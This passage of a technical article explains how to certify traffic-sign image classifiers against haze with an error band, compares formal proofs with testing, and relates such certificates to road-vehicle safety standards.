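Real pictures do not have to match the formula exactly if the proof allows for a small error $e_i$ in every pixel value:

$$x'_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_i + \varepsilon\,C + e_i, \qquad |e_i| \le \eta.$$

The perturbation set is now a band of width $\eta$ around the haze path. A verifier can split the haze range into pieces as before and treat the errors on each piece like a small norm ball. As in VeriDou, adding the errors last keeps the formula linear.

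In the two-pixel example, the margin is the lead of the right pixel over the left, minus a penalty if the left pixel is brighter than 0.5. The worst errors darken the right pixel by $\eta$ and brighten the left one by $\eta$. The lead shrinks by $2\eta$, and the penalty grows by $\eta$. At a haze strength of 0.6, where the margin was 0.06, it is now at least

$$0.06 - 3\eta.$$

The certificate therefore tolerates errors below 0.02, or about five brightness steps. It would tolerate larger errors over a shorter range of haze:

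| Certified haze limit | Smallest margin without errors | Errors tolerated below | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.207 | 53 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.113 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 5 |

Trained networks are usually much more sensitive. If the band starts at the clear picture, it contains the norm ball of radius $\eta$ around that picture, so $\eta$ must be below the network's norm-ball threshold. For the two small networks that Paterson and colleagues verified, this threshold was at most about 2.5 brightness steps on the published pictures. A band that narrow cannot cover the gap of 0.034 from blending stored values. It is better to verify the curved path of the physical blend and keep the band for errors that no simple formula describes.

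Camera noise alone may need a wider band than these networks allow. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the band has to contain all of them. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, $\eta$ must be about 0.086, or 22 brightness steps, to do this for 95% of pictures. If the program shrinks a larger camera picture from 128 by 128 pixels to this size, each new pixel averages 16 old ones, which cuts independent noise to a quarter and the required $\eta$ to about 0.022.

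Training for norm-ball robustness makes such widths possible but lowers accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network tested at shifts of 8/255 (0.031) in the verification competition misclassified over 40% of unaltered pictures.

Pairs of clear and foggy photographs would show how wide the band has to be. For each pair, a program can search for the haze strength and colour that bring the formula closest to the foggy photograph. The largest remaining pixel difference is the width the pair requires. If 100 randomly chosen pairs all fit within the band, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of all such pairs do.

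A tester can combine this share with the share of certified pictures. If the verifier certifies the full band for 90% of signs, and 97% of foggy photographs lie within their bands, the classifier is guaranteed to be right on at least 87% of the photographs, because at most 10% lack a certificate and at most 3% lie outside the band. The classifier may also be right on many of the remaining 13%.

### What testing and proof can each establish

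Berghoff and colleagues favour testing because it works for any network and any change that a program can simulate. It can also reveal patterns in the errors. One of their networks often failed in direct sunlight or very low light, so they knew what kind of training pictures to add. They warn that proofs can give "a false sense of security" if people forget how few kinds of change the proofs cover.

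Exact proofs do have a size limit. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists six exact verification methods and marks only one as suitable for large datasets, while it marks ten of eleven smoothing methods as suitable. But its table does not distinguish between verifying against noise on thousands of pixels and verifying against a single haze parameter, which is much easier.

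Tests with synthetic weather can also cover too few changes. Passing 1,000 tests with uniform haze doesn't show how a classifier handles patchy fog. Even for uniform haze, a test search can miss an early failure, as it did for the CIFAR-10 truck. When the haze formula has one parameter and the network is small enough to verify, a proof gives stronger evidence than a test with the same formula and often takes little extra effort.

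Photographs of real fog are the only evidence here that does not depend on a formula or a simulator, but a test needs many of them. A classifier has to label 299 independent photographs without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Collecting that many is hard because dense fog is rare in many places and consecutive frames of the same sign are not independent.

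Photographs are therefore best used to check whether the formula is close enough to reality, which takes far fewer of them. The proof can then cover the strengths between those photographed.

### Evidence for a safety case

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two international documents relevant to such evidence in road vehicles. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though no part is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a sign in fog. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, test how the system responds to them, look for unknown hazardous situations, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

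A haze certificate supports the part of this work that concerns known conditions, by showing that uniform haze up to a stated strength does not make the network misread particular signs. A counterexample also helps with this, because it gives a haze strength at which the network fails, and engineers can check whether the car will meet such conditions. Neither helps find unknown hazards, such as condensation on the sign or a lamp that lights up the fog behind it. Finding those requires driving in real weather and analysing what goes wrong.

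ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, build an argument from the evidence, and monitor the system after release. Neither document sets a minimum haze strength or requires a mathematical proof. The developer has to explain why the chosen evidence is sufficient.

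For a haze certificate, that explanation would have to address the four conditions. It could include the lowest visibility in which the car may drive, the distance at which it must read a sign, the haze strength that follows from these, and the measured width of the error band. A new camera could have different noise and store brightness differently, so the developer would have to measure the error band again. A retrained network would need new certificates, but the fog measurements would remain valid.
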